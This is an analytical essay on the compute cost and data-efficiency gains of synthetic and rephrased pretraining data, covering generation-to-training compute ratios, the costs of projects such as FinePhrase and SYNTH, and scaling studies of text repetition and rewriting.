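All these estimates of m come from benchmarks, where a model has to answer questions. Epoch AI's calculation also assumes that a new model learns as much from text written this way as from suitably good natural text. That is doubtful for a lot of pretraining data, because web text is full of specific facts, such as dates, and a generator that never learned them won't work them out by thinking for ten times as long. Villalobos and Atkinson excluded tasks that need specific factual knowledge from their estimate of one to two orders of magnitude.

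There is some direct evidence that generated reasoning helps. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) added model-written reasoning to existing documents and found, with up to 100 billion training tokens, that models learned more from the same data, especially for reasoning tasks. However, those models trained on both the reasoning itself and the human text. Epoch AI's case is harder because generated text has to replace human text.

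Other experiments have varied the generator instead, and the returns to a better one are small. *BeyondWeb* (2025) used three sizes of Llama 3 model to rewrite web text. Baseline accuracy was 45.5%, and training on the rewritten text raised it by 1.8 percentage points with the 1-billion-parameter generator, 3.3 points with the 3-billion one and 3.7 points with the 8-billion one. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) trained about 200 models for a similar comparison and found that data from a 70-billion-parameter generator was no better than data from an 8-billion one, and was consistently worse for one style of rewriting.

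I wouldn't read these results as a refutation, because in both, the generators rephrased existing text, so the knowledge came from the source. The second also trained 1-billion-parameter models on text from a 70-billion-parameter generator, whereas in Epoch AI's case the student is larger than its teacher. The closest test is in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), where models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters learned from text rephrased by generators of their own size. Stronger students gained more from the data. But the test used only 1.3 million tokens, and the benefit of a more capable generator eventually levelled off there as well.

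Rephrasing takes very little compute because a small model can do it. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) tested rephrasers from 135 million to 27 billion parameters, including one with 1.7 billion. If a model of that size rewrote text once for a 70-billion-parameter model, the ratio of generation compute to training compute would be 1.7/(3 × 70), or 0.008. The rephraser also has to read the original, which roughly doubles its work if the original is as long as the new version, but the ratio is still under 0.02. A developer who only wants more varied copies of good text can ignore this compute. Epoch AI's estimate, however, was for text better than the generator's ordinary output.

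### Discarded data, plateaus and sparse models

Epoch AI's calculation has no term for rejected output, so it sets the acceptance rate a to 1. Where developers check their data strictly, a is often much lower. *KARL* (2026), which trains search agents with RL, began one round with 13,882 generated question-and-answer pairs and kept 1,218 questions, or 8.8%. In the next round it kept 16.2%. Some of the discarded questions were probably correct but useless for training, since the filter also removed questions that the agent always solved. *VeriGeo* (2026) found that an average of 29% of generated geometry problems passed its checks directly, though the rate for the weakest of five models was 2.4%. Letting the models repair their failures recovered another 26% on average but used more tokens. An acceptance rate of 13.5%, which lies between KARL's two figures, raises Epoch AI's ratio from about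 1 to about 8.

The table shows how far the ratio moves under different inputs. It assumes in every case that one model trains on each token once.

| Case | m | a | Ng/Nt | Generation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing by a 1.7-billion model for a 70-billion one | 1 | 1 | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| Generator and trained model the same size | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Epoch AI's case | 10 | 1 | 0.32 | 1.05 |
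| Epoch AI's case with 25 times the thinking | 25 | 1 | 0.32 | 2.6 |
| A 70-billion model writing for an 8-billion one | 1 | 1 | 8.75 | 2.9 |
| Epoch AI's case, keeping 13.5% | 10 | 0.135 | 0.32 | 7.8 |
| Both changes to Epoch AI's case | 25 | 0.135 | 0.32 | 20 |

The 70-to-8 case follows the setup in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025), where a large Llama model generates the training data for a small one. This setup is common in distillation but rare at the frontier.

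Epoch AI's case also assumes that the generator can improve its output tenfold by thinking longer. As Epoch AI warned, the benefit usually levels off at ten to a hundred times the compute, and Ruiloba Portilla found such plateaus in every period examined. A tenfold step fits within that limit, though with little to spare if m is 25 or 60, and a hundredfold step probably exceeds it.

The step from ten times the compute to 3.2 times the parameters assumes dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many current models are sparse and use only a small part of their parameters, the active ones, for each token. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model took nine times as much compute to train as the smaller one. By the Chinchilla rule it should have three times the parameters, but it has only 1.4 times as many active parameters (5.1 billion against 3.6 billion). If the smaller model wrote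 training data for the larger and reasoned nine times as long about each token, the ratio would be 2.1, about twice what the dense calculation gives. Training small models on extra tokens also raises the ratio. In the limiting case, where the successor is no larger than the generator and all the extra compute goes to training on more tokens, Epoch AI's ratio rises to 3.3.

Low utilisation can further increase the chip-hours needed for generation. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports utilisation of 39% to 42% for its pretraining runs, well above the 5% to 20% that Denain and Wu assumed for RL. If generation runs at 10% utilisation and pretraining at 40%, generation that uses as many FLOP as pretraining takes four times as many chip-hours, so the two together take five times as many as pretraining alone.

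### When data stops being a separate input

Data reduces to compute only if the ratio of generation compute to training compute, R, is stable, though R need not be low. Total compute is then C = T × (1 + R), where T is training compute.

If R is constant, T is a fixed fraction of C. On the logarithmic scale that forecasters use, generation therefore lowers training compute by a fixed amount, 0.3 orders of magnitude at R = 1 and 0.95 at R = 8. If total compute grows fourfold a year, R = 8 causes a one-time delay of about 19 months. After that, training compute grows as fast as it would with unlimited human text.

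R stays constant only if each model can write the data for a successor that is a fixed multiple larger, while m, a and the replacement value of the data hold steady. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes a similar loop, called iterated distillation and amplification. A developer boosts a model by giving it more inference compute, trains a new model to match the boosted performance without the extra compute, and repeats. Ord calculates that AlphaGo Zero went through about 1,160 rounds before it stopped improving. He thinks it is unclear whether the loop works for language models, since it might, for example, level off quickly or need larger and larger models at each step. As of late 2025, no lab was known to have made it work for language models.

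The ratio might instead rise with scale. Suppose R grows as T to the power b. Once R is well above 1, nearly all compute goes to generation, and training compute grows only as

T ∝ C^(1/(1+b))

If total compute grows fourfold a year, training compute eventually grows about 2.5-fold a year with b at 0.5 and twofold with b at 1. The slowdown is smaller at first, because generation uses only half of total compute when the ratio is 1. At that point, training compute still grows threefold a year with b at 0.5.

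The ratio could plausibly rise if the generator stops improving while the models it teaches keep growing. If each tenfold gain in training compute requires s orders of magnitude of extra thinking, and the trained model's size grows with the square root of its compute, then b is s − ½. On Epoch AI's ten-for-ten exchange, s is 1 and b is 0.5, so the ratio is about 1 for a successor with ten times the generator's compute, 3.3 for a hundred times and 10.5 for a thousand. With Ruiloba Portilla's figure of 1.4 for s, b is 0.9. If the acceptance rate also falls as the material gets harder, b is higher still.

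With simple rephrasing, b is negative. The rephraser does the same work for a large model as for a small one, so s is 0 and the ratio falls as training runs grow. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) found this pattern. Its data pipeline took 26.7% of total compute for a 400-million-parameter model and 19.2% for a 1.1-billion-parameter model, so the ratio dropped from 0.36 to 0.24 while pretraining compute rose about fourfold. That gives a b of roughly −0.3, but from only two points, both far below frontier scale.

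The generation ratio for a whole training run could rise over the next few years even if the ratio per synthetic token stays constant, because developers need synthetic tokens only for the part of a dataset that human text can't fill. If the effective human stock is 300 trillion tokens, a run on 600 trillion uses half synthetic data, and a run on 3,000 trillion uses nine-tenths. If every synthetic token has a generation ratio of 1, the ratio for the whole run climbs from 0 to 0.5 to 0.9 and then levels off near 1. Extrapolating the early part of that climb would wrongly predict a permanent slowdown.

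Finally, no amount of compute may be enough to generate useful synthetic tokens. If the generator's output stops improving before it is good enough to teach the next model, R is effectively infinite and training is data-bound. By the Chinchilla rule, 300 trillion tokens support a run of about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A developer can go beyond that by training larger models on the same text. Epoch AI calculated that, if the Chinchilla formula holds at that scale, a developer could undertrain by a factor of up to 3,000 before extra compute lowered the loss only a tenth as fast as it would if model size and data grew together.

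The ratio can differ between kinds of data. It might be steady for proofs and programs, while knowledge that nobody has written down might be impossible to produce with any amount of compute. An average ratio across all kinds of data would then be meaningless, since it is finite only if the forecaster leaves out the data that compute can't produce.

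## What have large rephrasing projects cost, and what did they save?

Developers have published more detailed costs for rephrasing than for other kinds of synthetic data. In rephrasing, a generator rewrites text that people wrote. Developers do this to save training compute, because a model learns more from each rewritten token, even though human text is still plentiful at the scale of these projects.

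### From web page to training data

A rephrasing pipeline starts with web pages, usually filtered for quality. Most of the experiments in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, from a team at Hugging Face, used pages that a classifier had scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for educational value. A program then puts each page into a prompt that asks for a new version, such as a list of frequently asked questions. A small language model writes that version, and the developer mixes the results with ordinary web text.

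Tramel (2026), in *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, gives the example of a sentence about California, which generated about 285 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2019, nearly a fifth of it from solar power. The rephrased sentence has different wording and structure but the same state, year and figures. (Tramel researches synthetic data at the chipmaker Nvidia.)

Checks on the output can be loose. The Hugging Face team examined 1,000 maths problems from each of two generators with 1.7 billion parameters. Every problem from Qwen 3 had a solution section, while only 68% of those from SmolLM2 had complete solutions. Yet models learned more from SmolLM2's data. The team attributes this to Qwen 3's problems being too alike, since 115 of them opened with identical text. A verifier that required complete solutions would have rejected about a third of SmolLM2's problems. The acceptance rate for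 this kind of work is close to 1 in the formula for the generation ratio.

A model that writes data from scratch has to supply the facts as well as the wording. Microsoft's early Phi models learned largely from textbook-style text written by larger models, and Cosmopedia, an open attempt to reproduce the method, contains 25 billion tokens. Tramel objects that this approach requires somebody to make an endless list of everything a model should know. The web already contains most of that knowledge, so a rephraser only has to present it better.

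The extra effort of writing from scratch may not improve training data much either. *BeyondWeb: Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI, 2025) compared Cosmopedia, a dataset written from scratch, with plain summaries of web pages by an 8-billion-parameter model. Small models trained on half web text and half synthetic text scored 47.1% with Cosmopedia and 46.7% with the summaries.

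Rephrased text also works better when mixed with web text. The Hugging Face team trained models with 1.2 billion parameters and averaged their scores, out of 100, over twelve benchmarks. Models trained only on pages rewritten as tutorials scored 12.3, those trained on DCLM, a well-filtered web dataset, scored 13.8, and those trained on half tutorials and half web text scored 14.3. Most of the gain from mixing was in everyday language understanding, which models learned poorly from the rewritten pages alone.

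### The price per token

The Hugging Face team used its findings to build FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens. The team ran SmolLM2 on 100 Nvidia H100 chips to rewrite web pages as maths problems, tables, tutorials and lists of questions. Each chip produced about 9,200 tokens a second, so the job took about 14,700 GPU-hours, or six days, and would cost about $29,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

The team compared this with earlier projects. The table adds the time per billion tokens.

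| Dataset | Generator | Tokens | H100-hours | H100-hours per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2, 1.7 billion parameters | 486 billion | 14,700 | 30 |
| SYNTH | mostly fine-tuned 12-billion models | 80 billion | 6,145 | 77 |
| Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B | 25 billion | over 10,000 | over 400 |
| REWIRE | Llama 3.3 70B | 400 billion | about 352,000 | about 880 |

The Hugging Face comparison lists SYNTH at 4,000 hours. That figure comes from *It's All Training*, in which SYNTH's developers, led by the French company Pleias, published their accounts. The other figures are less certain because the projects reported their costs in different ways and may have used different settings.

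REWIRE used about thirty times as much compute per token as FinePhrase. Its generator is forty times larger, and its prompt asks for a long plan and an "internal monologue" before the improved text. If the 400 billion tokens cover only the improved text, REWIRE also spent compute generating a lot of text that no model trained on.

REWIRE's developers argued that rewriting poor pages well takes a large model. The Hugging Face team tested this and mostly disagreed. Generators with 12 billion or 27 billion parameters took 5 to 10 times as much GPU time as small ones and usually did worse. With the prompt for maths problems, data from a 1-billion-parameter generator scored 15.3, and data from a 27-billion one scored 14.8. For the two largest models the team trained, the 12-billion generator did better, by 0.4 and 0.2 points.

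Scores varied by 0.2 to 0.5 points between otherwise identical runs, so for differences that small, "no better" is a safer conclusion than "worse". REWIRE's own prompt was a partial exception. With it, a 4-billion-parameter generator beat a 1-billion-parameter one by about 0.9 points, perhaps because a very small model struggles to follow instructions with several steps.

### GPU-hours and FLOP give different prices

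To compare these costs with the cost of training, we need to know how fast the same chip trains a model. An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP per second, and Pleias measured a utilisation of about 30% while training a 600-million-parameter model. At that utilisation, the chip does about 297 trillion useful FLOP per second. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, it can train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 6,200 tokens per second, or a 70-billion-parameter model on about 710.

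SmolLM2 generated 9,200 tokens a second, and the 8-billion-parameter model trains on 6,200 a second. Generating tokens therefore takes about 67% as long as training the 8-billion model on them, and about 8% as long as training the 70-billion model.

The ratio of generation to training compute is much lower when measured in FLOP. With a 1.7-billion-parameter generator, it is 1.7/(3 × 8), or 0.07, for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.008, as calculated earlier, for the 70-billion-parameter one. Generation takes about 9.5 times as much chip time as its FLOP count would lead one to expect.

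Most of the gap comes from how chips generate text. In training, the chip processes all the tokens of a document at once. In generation, each new token depends on the one before, so the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory for each token and does only a little arithmetic each time. Its arithmetic units therefore spend much of their time waiting. Developers reduce this waiting by generating text for many pages at once. The Hugging Face team also used speculative decoding, in which the software predicts the next several tokens and the model checks them together. This works well for rephrasing because the output often repeats phrases from the page.

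SmolLM2 used about 3% of the chip's peak speed, counting only the tokens it wrote. But it also had to read each source page. FinePhrase's outputs average 360 tokens, so if the source pages averaged twice that, SmolLM2 processed three tokens for every one it wrote. That would raise utilisation to about 9.5%, which is within the range that Denain and Wu assumed for RL. It would also explain a factor of three of the gap, leaving another factor of three due to slow generation.

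The gap is smaller for some other projects. The next table compares the cost of generating each dataset with the cost of training a model once on every token, at 30% utilisation.

| Dataset | FLOP ratio, 8-billion model | GPU-time ratio, 8-billion model | GPU-time ratio, 70-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinePhrase | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| SYNTH | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| REWIRE | 2.9 | 20 | 2.2 |

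Chip time is therefore about 3.4 times the FLOP-based estimate for SYNTH, 6.7 times for REWIRE and 9.5 times for FinePhrase. If training ran at 40% utilisation instead, all three ratios would be a third larger.

### How much training the data saved

DatologyAI has published the best-known savings. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on BeyondWeb reached the same average accuracy after 23.2 billion tokens as an identical model did after 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, an open web dataset, a speed-up of 7.7 times. The speed-up was 2.7 times against the best synthetic part of Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset.

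DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has an interest in reporting large gains. It chose RedPajama as a baseline partly because the dataset has had little filtering, which also makes it easy to beat. BeyondWeb's source pages come from a high-quality selection of DCLM, so some of the 7.7x gain is probably due to better pages rather than rephrasing. The comparison with Nemotron-CC is fairer.

Both speed-ups count only training tokens. Tramel added the FLOP for generation, assuming that a model had written all 23.2 billion tokens. With a 3-billion-parameter generator, generation adds 13% to the training compute, bringing the total to 14% of the compute needed with RedPajama. With an 8-billion-parameter generator, it adds 33%, bringing the total to 17%. Including generation reduces the speed-up from 7.7 to between about 6 and 7.

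The speed-up is smaller still when measured in chip time. If the 3-billion-parameter generator used its chips as inefficiently as FinePhrase's did, generation would take about 1.2 times as long as training, and the speed-up would be about 3.5. If only 40% of the tokens were synthetic, as in the mixtures DatologyAI used for competing datasets, the speed-up would be about 5.3. These are still large savings, even with all the generation time counted against a single training run.

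Rephrasing can fail to save chip time when the trained model is small. In the 2024 work that introduced web rephrasing for pretraining, a model learned about as much from 85 billion rephrased tokens as from 300 billion tokens of real text, according to Tramel's summary. The generator had 7 billion parameters and the trained model about 1.3 billion. If all the generation were counted toward one training run, the total would be about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, compared with 2.3 × 10²¹ for training on the real text. That saves a fifth of the FLOP, but generation uses chips inefficiently, so the run would probably take more chip time. Rephrasing yields a net saving once several models share the data or a larger model trains on it.

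SYNTH has the fullest accounts, though its method goes beyond ordinary rephrasing. Pleias started from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. One fine-tuned model wrote about a hundred questions on each passage, and another answered them with step-by-step reasoning, using the passage and a related one as sources. The pipeline also produced arithmetic problems, creative writing and editing tasks.

Over the whole project, including development, generation took 10,804 GPU-hours and training took 4,936. Only 6,145 GPU-hours went into the final dataset, so at least 4,600 hours of generation went to trials and discarded versions. Calculating GPU-hours per token from the finished dataset leaves out this work, and the other projects' figures may have similar omissions.

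Pleias also trained three identical 600-million-parameter models, one each on SYNTH, Wikipedia and educational PDFs. The table divides the cost of SYNTH equally among the four models that trained on it.

| Training data | Training (GPU-hours) | Share of generation (GPU-hours) | Total (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH | 843 | 1,536 | 2,379 |
| Wikipedia | about 945 | none | about 945 |
| Educational PDFs | about 1,019 | none | about 1,019 |

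The model trained on SYNTH scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice questions than the other two, even after those two had extra training in answering questions. Pleias calls this a comparison at equal compute, but only the training compute was equal. Including its share of the compute used to generate the dataset, the SYNTH model took about 2.4 times as many GPU-hours. If no other model had shared the dataset, it would have taken about seven times as many.

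SYNTH still seems to have used little compute compared with models trained on far more web text. Qwen3-0.6B, which is about the same size, trained on roughly 36 trillion tokens and scored 4.7 points higher on multiple choice and 0.7 higher on open-ended questions. At 30% utilisation, that training would take about 120,000 GPU-hours, or fifty times SYNTH's total.

The saving depends on SYNTH's narrow coverage. On 600 Wikipedia topics outside the seed articles, the largest SYNTH model declined to answer 67% of the time, and its accuracy on the facts it stated fell from 82% to 62%. A web-trained model with the same number of active parameters declined 7% of the time, and its accuracy stayed at 81%.

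SYNTH's totals exclude 81,264 calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the examples that Pleias used to fine-tune its generators. The calls produced 133 million tokens, compared with 80 billion in the dataset. Even if each of these tokens took a hundred times as much compute as one in the dataset, they would add only about a sixth to the compute used for generation. But the project needed an existing, stronger model to write the examples.

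### Nemotron, Kimi K2 and Trinity

For larger datasets, the public figures are mostly token counts. Nemotron-CC has 6.3 trillion tokens, and a 12-billion-parameter generator wrote 1.9 trillion of them. Tramel calculates that this took about 4.6 × 10²² FLOP, or about 15% of what an 8-billion-parameter model needs to train on the whole dataset. At SYNTH's measured speed for generators of that size, it would take about 146,000 GPU-hours, or about half the GPU time for that training. The true figure could be lower, since SYNTH's generators read a lot of source text for each answer.

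Tramel also estimates that renting an H100 to run a 3-billion-parameter generator costs $14 to $35 per billion tokens. FinePhrase's smaller generator cost $76 to $91 per billion tokens at the same rental prices, which suggests that his estimates are optimistic. He expects the price per token to fall about tenfold with each new line of chips. New chips also make training cheaper, so the generation ratio will fall only if generation gets cheaper faster than training does.

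Kimi K2 is a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Tramel, its developers found that ten different rephrasings of a text, each used once, taught a model at least as much as one rephrasing used ten times. Using one rephrasing ten times would cut the generation ratio to a tenth, but if variety matters, developers have to give up some of that reduction.

Arcee AI reported pretraining its Trinity Large model on about 17 trillion tokens, more than 8 trillion of them synthetic. DatologyAI researchers co-wrote Trinity's technical report. At FinePhrase's speed, generating 8 trillion tokens would take about 240,000 GPU-hours, or about $480,000 at $2 an hour. The actual cost depends on Trinity's generator and prompts, but even trillions of rephrased tokens need not be a large expense for a company that trains models of this size.

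### Cheap rephrasing and better data

Rephrasing takes very little compute compared with a frontier training run. Under the Chinchilla rule, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 18 trillion tokens and takes about 94 million H100-hours at 30% utilisation. SmolLM2 could generate all 18 trillion tokens in about 550,000 H100-hours, or 0.6% of the training time. A generator ten times slower would still need only about 6%, which a forecaster could ignore.

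That price is for reformatting facts already in the source text. DatologyAI found that a generator model's ability didn't predict the quality of its data. According to Tramel, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest benchmark scores of the models DatologyAI tried but produced the best data.

These results seem to weaken the broader claim that using more compute can produce better data. But like the earlier comparisons of generator sizes, they may hold only for rephrasing, which may be too easy for a more capable generator to do better. A developer whose model has already learned what human text can teach would need a generator that adds something the source text lacks, and these projects were not designed to test whether more compute helps with that.

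These figures suggest how much Epoch AI's estimate leaves out, because its generation ratio of about 1 counts FLOP rather than chip time. If the gap between the two is 3.4 to 9.5, as it was here, generation would take 3.6 to 10 times as many chip-hours as training. The gap might be smaller in Epoch AI's case, because a generator that reasons at length reads little source text for each token it writes. But the developer would also have to check the output and discard the failures, and FinePhrase kept its price low partly by skipping that step.

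## How far can compute stretch a fixed stock of human text?

The developers of those rephrasing projects could always have collected more web pages. A test of whether data reduces to compute has to fix the amount of human text, allow unlimited compute, and measure how much the model improves. Several groups tried this in 2025 and 2026. They worked at small scale, because they could cheaply imitate a shortage by training on a few hundred million or a few billion tokens and using far more compute on them than a developer normally would.

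The studies use similar methods to measure how far compute stretches text. Researchers train models on different amounts of fresh human text and record how well each one does. They then train another model on little text but with a lot of extra compute, and estimate how much fresh text would have given the same result. If a model trained this way on 200 million tokens does as well as one trained on 300 million fresh tokens would, compute has stretched the text by a factor of 1.5.

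Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer who uses a hundred times more compute on the same text needs to stretch it about tenfold to avoid any loss from the shortage, and the required stretch grows with compute.

### Repeating the text

The simplest way to use more compute on the same text is to train on it for more epochs, or full passes. The main early study, *Scaling data-constrained language models* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023), fitted a formula in which each extra epoch lowers the loss by less than the one before. Developers took from it the rule of thumb that about four epochs are worthwhile.

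Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that repetition can also do harm. They gave models 200 million tokens of web text and no compute limit. After enough epochs, a model with 300 million parameters began to overfit, memorising its training text and getting worse at predicting new text. Larger models hardly helped, as increasing the parameters tenfold improved the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The 2023 formula does not predict this reversal because Muennighoff and colleagues left out most of the runs that overfitted.

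The remedy was weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each update and so discourages memorising. The usual value is 0.1, but the largest models in the study did best at 3.2. With that change, bigger models were always better, and the loss closely followed

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

with N in billions of parameters. The best loss without the stronger weight decay was 3.75. By this formula, an infinitely large model trained on 200 million tokens would match the standard recipe on 2.29 times as much text. The 1.4-billion-parameter model that they actually trained reached 2.09 times.

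Training several models and averaging their predictions worked better still. Each model in such an ensemble sees the same text in a different order and starts from different random weights, so it learns somewhat different things. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each beat 3.43, the best loss a single model of any size could reach. Kim and colleagues estimate that infinitely many infinitely large models would reach a loss of 3.17, which is a stretch of 5.17. Their best real ensemble had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each and reached a stretch of 3.75.

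For 200 million tokens, the Chinchilla rule recommends training a 10-million-parameter model for a single pass over the data. Each ensemble member was 140 times larger and made 16 passes, the epoch count that Kim and colleagues suggest for ensembles. Training five of them takes about 11,000 times the FLOP of the recommended run.

An ensemble also takes more compute to use, since every member has to run. Distilling it into a single model removes most of that extra compute. In one experiment, eight models with 300 million parameters each wrote new text without any prompt, and a fresh model of the same size trained on a mixture of their output and the real text. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. Even with a single 300-million-parameter teacher, the student outperformed the teacher. The student probably combines what the teacher learned with what it learns from its own random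 start, much as a two-member ensemble would. Neither result relied on text from an outside generator.

The study's largest gain in data efficiency came from specialist text. Kim and colleagues further trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical web text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three maths benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens, which they count as a 17.5-fold gain. Some of this gain came from better training settings. Smaller batches alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, and the model trained on 73 billion tokens did not have that improvement.

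### Rewriting each document many times

*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, by several of the same researchers, tested whether a generator could get more out of the same 200 million tokens. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote each of 164,000 web documents as a Wikipedia-style article, up to 32 times. A 300-million-parameter model trained on the real text alone, with well-tuned repetition and weight decay, had a loss of 3.55. Adding rewrites lowered the loss steadily until it levelled off at 3.41 with 32 rewrites per document. This drop of 0.14 means the model gives the correct next token about 15% more probability on average, and it amounts to a stretch of 1.48 beyond what repetition had achieved.

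Developers normally shuffle the rewrites among all the other documents. Placing every rewrite of a document one after another, with the original at the end, raised the stretch to 1.64. A third method splits the document into pieces and has the generator write a short rationale at each gap, explaining how the next piece follows from the text so far. With 32 rationales per document, the stretch was 1.80. The researchers call these long, joined texts megadocs.

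Megadocs' best advantage in loss over ordinary rewriting grew from 0.02 at four generations per document to 0.07 at 32. Most of that growth came from longer training, because a model could train for five times as many steps on megadocs before it overfitted. When the researchers held the training settings fixed, the advantage stopped growing.

The 32 rewrites averaged 708 tokens each, or 3.7 billion tokens in all, and had the same effect as 96 million human tokens. Each rewritten token therefore replaced about a fortieth of a human token. The rationales were shorter and had more effect, so each of their tokens replaced about a fourteenth of a human token.

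Part of this value may have come from outside the 200 million tokens. Going by the figure for Llama 3 8B, the generator had been trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as much text as its student. The researchers offer several reasons to think the gain is not just distillation from a better model. For example, students with 1.5 billion parameters gained more from the synthetic text than smaller ones did, but they should have gained less if the benefit came from the gap between generator and student.

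I don't think this settles it, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens is still far behind Llama. Another of their results can be read either way. Training a model on text written by its twin doesn't help in a large ensemble, because ensembling already provides the same benefit. Rewriting by Llama, however, reduced the lowest loss an ensemble could reach by at least 0.12. The researchers take this as a sign that rewriting works differently from distillation, but a generator that brought in outside knowledge would have the same effect.

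### What SynPro cost and gained

SynPro, the method in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, involves more work on the generator. Its developers pretrained models with 400 million, 1.1 billion and 2 billion parameters on a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla rule recommends. A 1-billion-parameter generator rephrased each document and also turned it into questions, comparisons and other exercises. The developers trained the generator with RL, rewarding text that was well written, faithful to its source and useful to the model being pretrained at that point in its training. Each time that model stopped improving, they retrained the generator and produced a new batch of text, for three rounds in all.

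The developers used accuracy on nine benchmarks to measure how far each method stretched the text. For the 400-million-parameter model, repeating 0.8 billion tokens matched training on 6.6 billion fresh ones, while SynPro matched 34.1 billion, or 5.2 times as many. The ratio fell to 3.7 at 1.1 billion parameters and 3.4 at 2 billion.

The SynPro paper reports loss only for the 1.1-billion-parameter model. On unseen web text, the loss was 2.855 with repetition and 2.771 with SynPro. On the Pile, a more varied collection, it was 2.923 with repetition and 2.772 with SynPro. The megadocs paper converts loss to an amount of text with the formula L = 1.30/D^0.23 + 1.89, where D is in billions of tokens. Applied to SynPro's web-text figures, the formula gives a stretch of only about 1.5 over repetition. This conversion is rough because the models and tokenisers differ, but the result is well below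 3.7.

Benchmark accuracy probably exaggerates how far synthetic data stretches human text. Accuracy rises very slowly with more text at these scales, so a small gain corresponds to a very large number of extra tokens. With the 400-million-parameter model, average accuracy was 51.2% with 48 billion fresh tokens and 51.3% with 61 billion. Another reason is that SynPro's question-and-answer text resembles the format of some benchmarks.

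The paper gives two accounts of what SynPro costs. The first makes it look expensive, at 5.0 times plain repetition for the 400-million-parameter model and 2.6 times for the 1.1-billion one. The second is the source of the low generation ratios given earlier, 0.36 and 0.24. The figures fit together once the number of passes is taken into account:

| H100 GPU-hours | 400 million parameters | 1.1 billion parameters |
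|---|---|---|
| One pass over the human text | 2.7 | 19.2 |
| One round of generation | 10.9 | 29.8 |
| Whole run: generator training | 26 | 29 |
| Whole run: generation | 33 | 89 |
| Whole run: pretraining | 162 | 496 |
| Whole run: total | 221 | 614 |

The first account compares one round of generation with a single pass over the human text. But the smaller model trained on 48 billion tokens, equivalent to 60 passes, and needed only three rounds of generation.

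Neither account compares SynPro with what a developer would otherwise have done, which is to repeat the text until the model stopped improving. Repetition took 10.9 billion training tokens (about 37 GPU-hours) for the smaller model and 39.3 billion (about 343 GPU-hours) for the larger. SynPro took 6.0 times as much compute as repetition for the smaller model and 1.8 times as much for the larger.

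SynPro's developers also replaced the outside generator with one built from their own 400-million-parameter model, after some instruction training. Average accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 50.3% for the original generator and 46.8% for repetition. Most of the gain over repetition therefore remained without a stronger model to write the text, although the instruction examples and the models that scored the generator's output still came from outside.

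### How much of the mixture should be synthetic?

A well-known result seems to limit how far developers can stretch human text with synthetic data. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* reports separate scaling laws for different kinds of synthetic text, fitted to over 1,000 trained models. Models trained only on rephrased web pages learned no faster than those trained on raw web text, and the fitted curves suggest rephrased text does worse as models get larger. Models trained only on model-written textbooks did clearly worse. However, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone with a fifth to a tenth of the tokens when the data budget was large.

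One study concluded that the best share of rephrased text is about 30%. This figure is an interpolation, since the study's finer search tested 20% and 50% but nothing in between, although the one-third mixture in its main experiments supports it. For text rewritten as questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50% to 30% as models and datasets grew. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in small runs.

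In these experiments, the number of web tokens that a synthetic token replaces depends heavily on how much of the dataset is synthetic. If a dataset with 30% rephrased text is worth five times as many web tokens, each synthetic token is worth about 14 web tokens, because 0.7 + 0.3 × 14 is about 5. If the whole dataset is synthetic, each token is worth about one web token. The web text was also unfiltered, which makes the synthetic tokens look more valuable than they would compared with clean text.

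If synthetic text could never exceed 30% of the training mix, adding it could expand a dataset to at most 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times its original token count. But human text was not scarce in this study, so each synthetic token replaced a fresh human one. When human text is capped, a synthetic token instead replaces another repetition of a token the model has already read ten or twenty times. The best mixtures in the megadocs experiments drew 75% to 90% of their training tokens from the synthetic stream. The 30% figure is good advice for a developer with plenty of human text, but weak evidence about how much synthetic text a developer who has run out should use.

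### A formula for the value of repeated text

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted a formula that covers both situations. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion tokens of human text. They then added either repeated text or paraphrases by SmolLM2, the generator behind FinePhrase. The formula is the Chinchilla one with an extra term:

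L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + η × D′)^β

D′ is the number of added tokens, and η is their replacement value, between 0 and 1. The value falls as a developer adds more of them. If r is the ratio of added tokens to human ones, the fitted form is

η = (Q/r) × (1 − e^(−r/Q))

The first added tokens are worth nearly as much as fresh ones. As r grows, the total contribution of the added tokens levels off at Q times that of the human text, so they can stretch the human text by a factor of at most 1 + Q.

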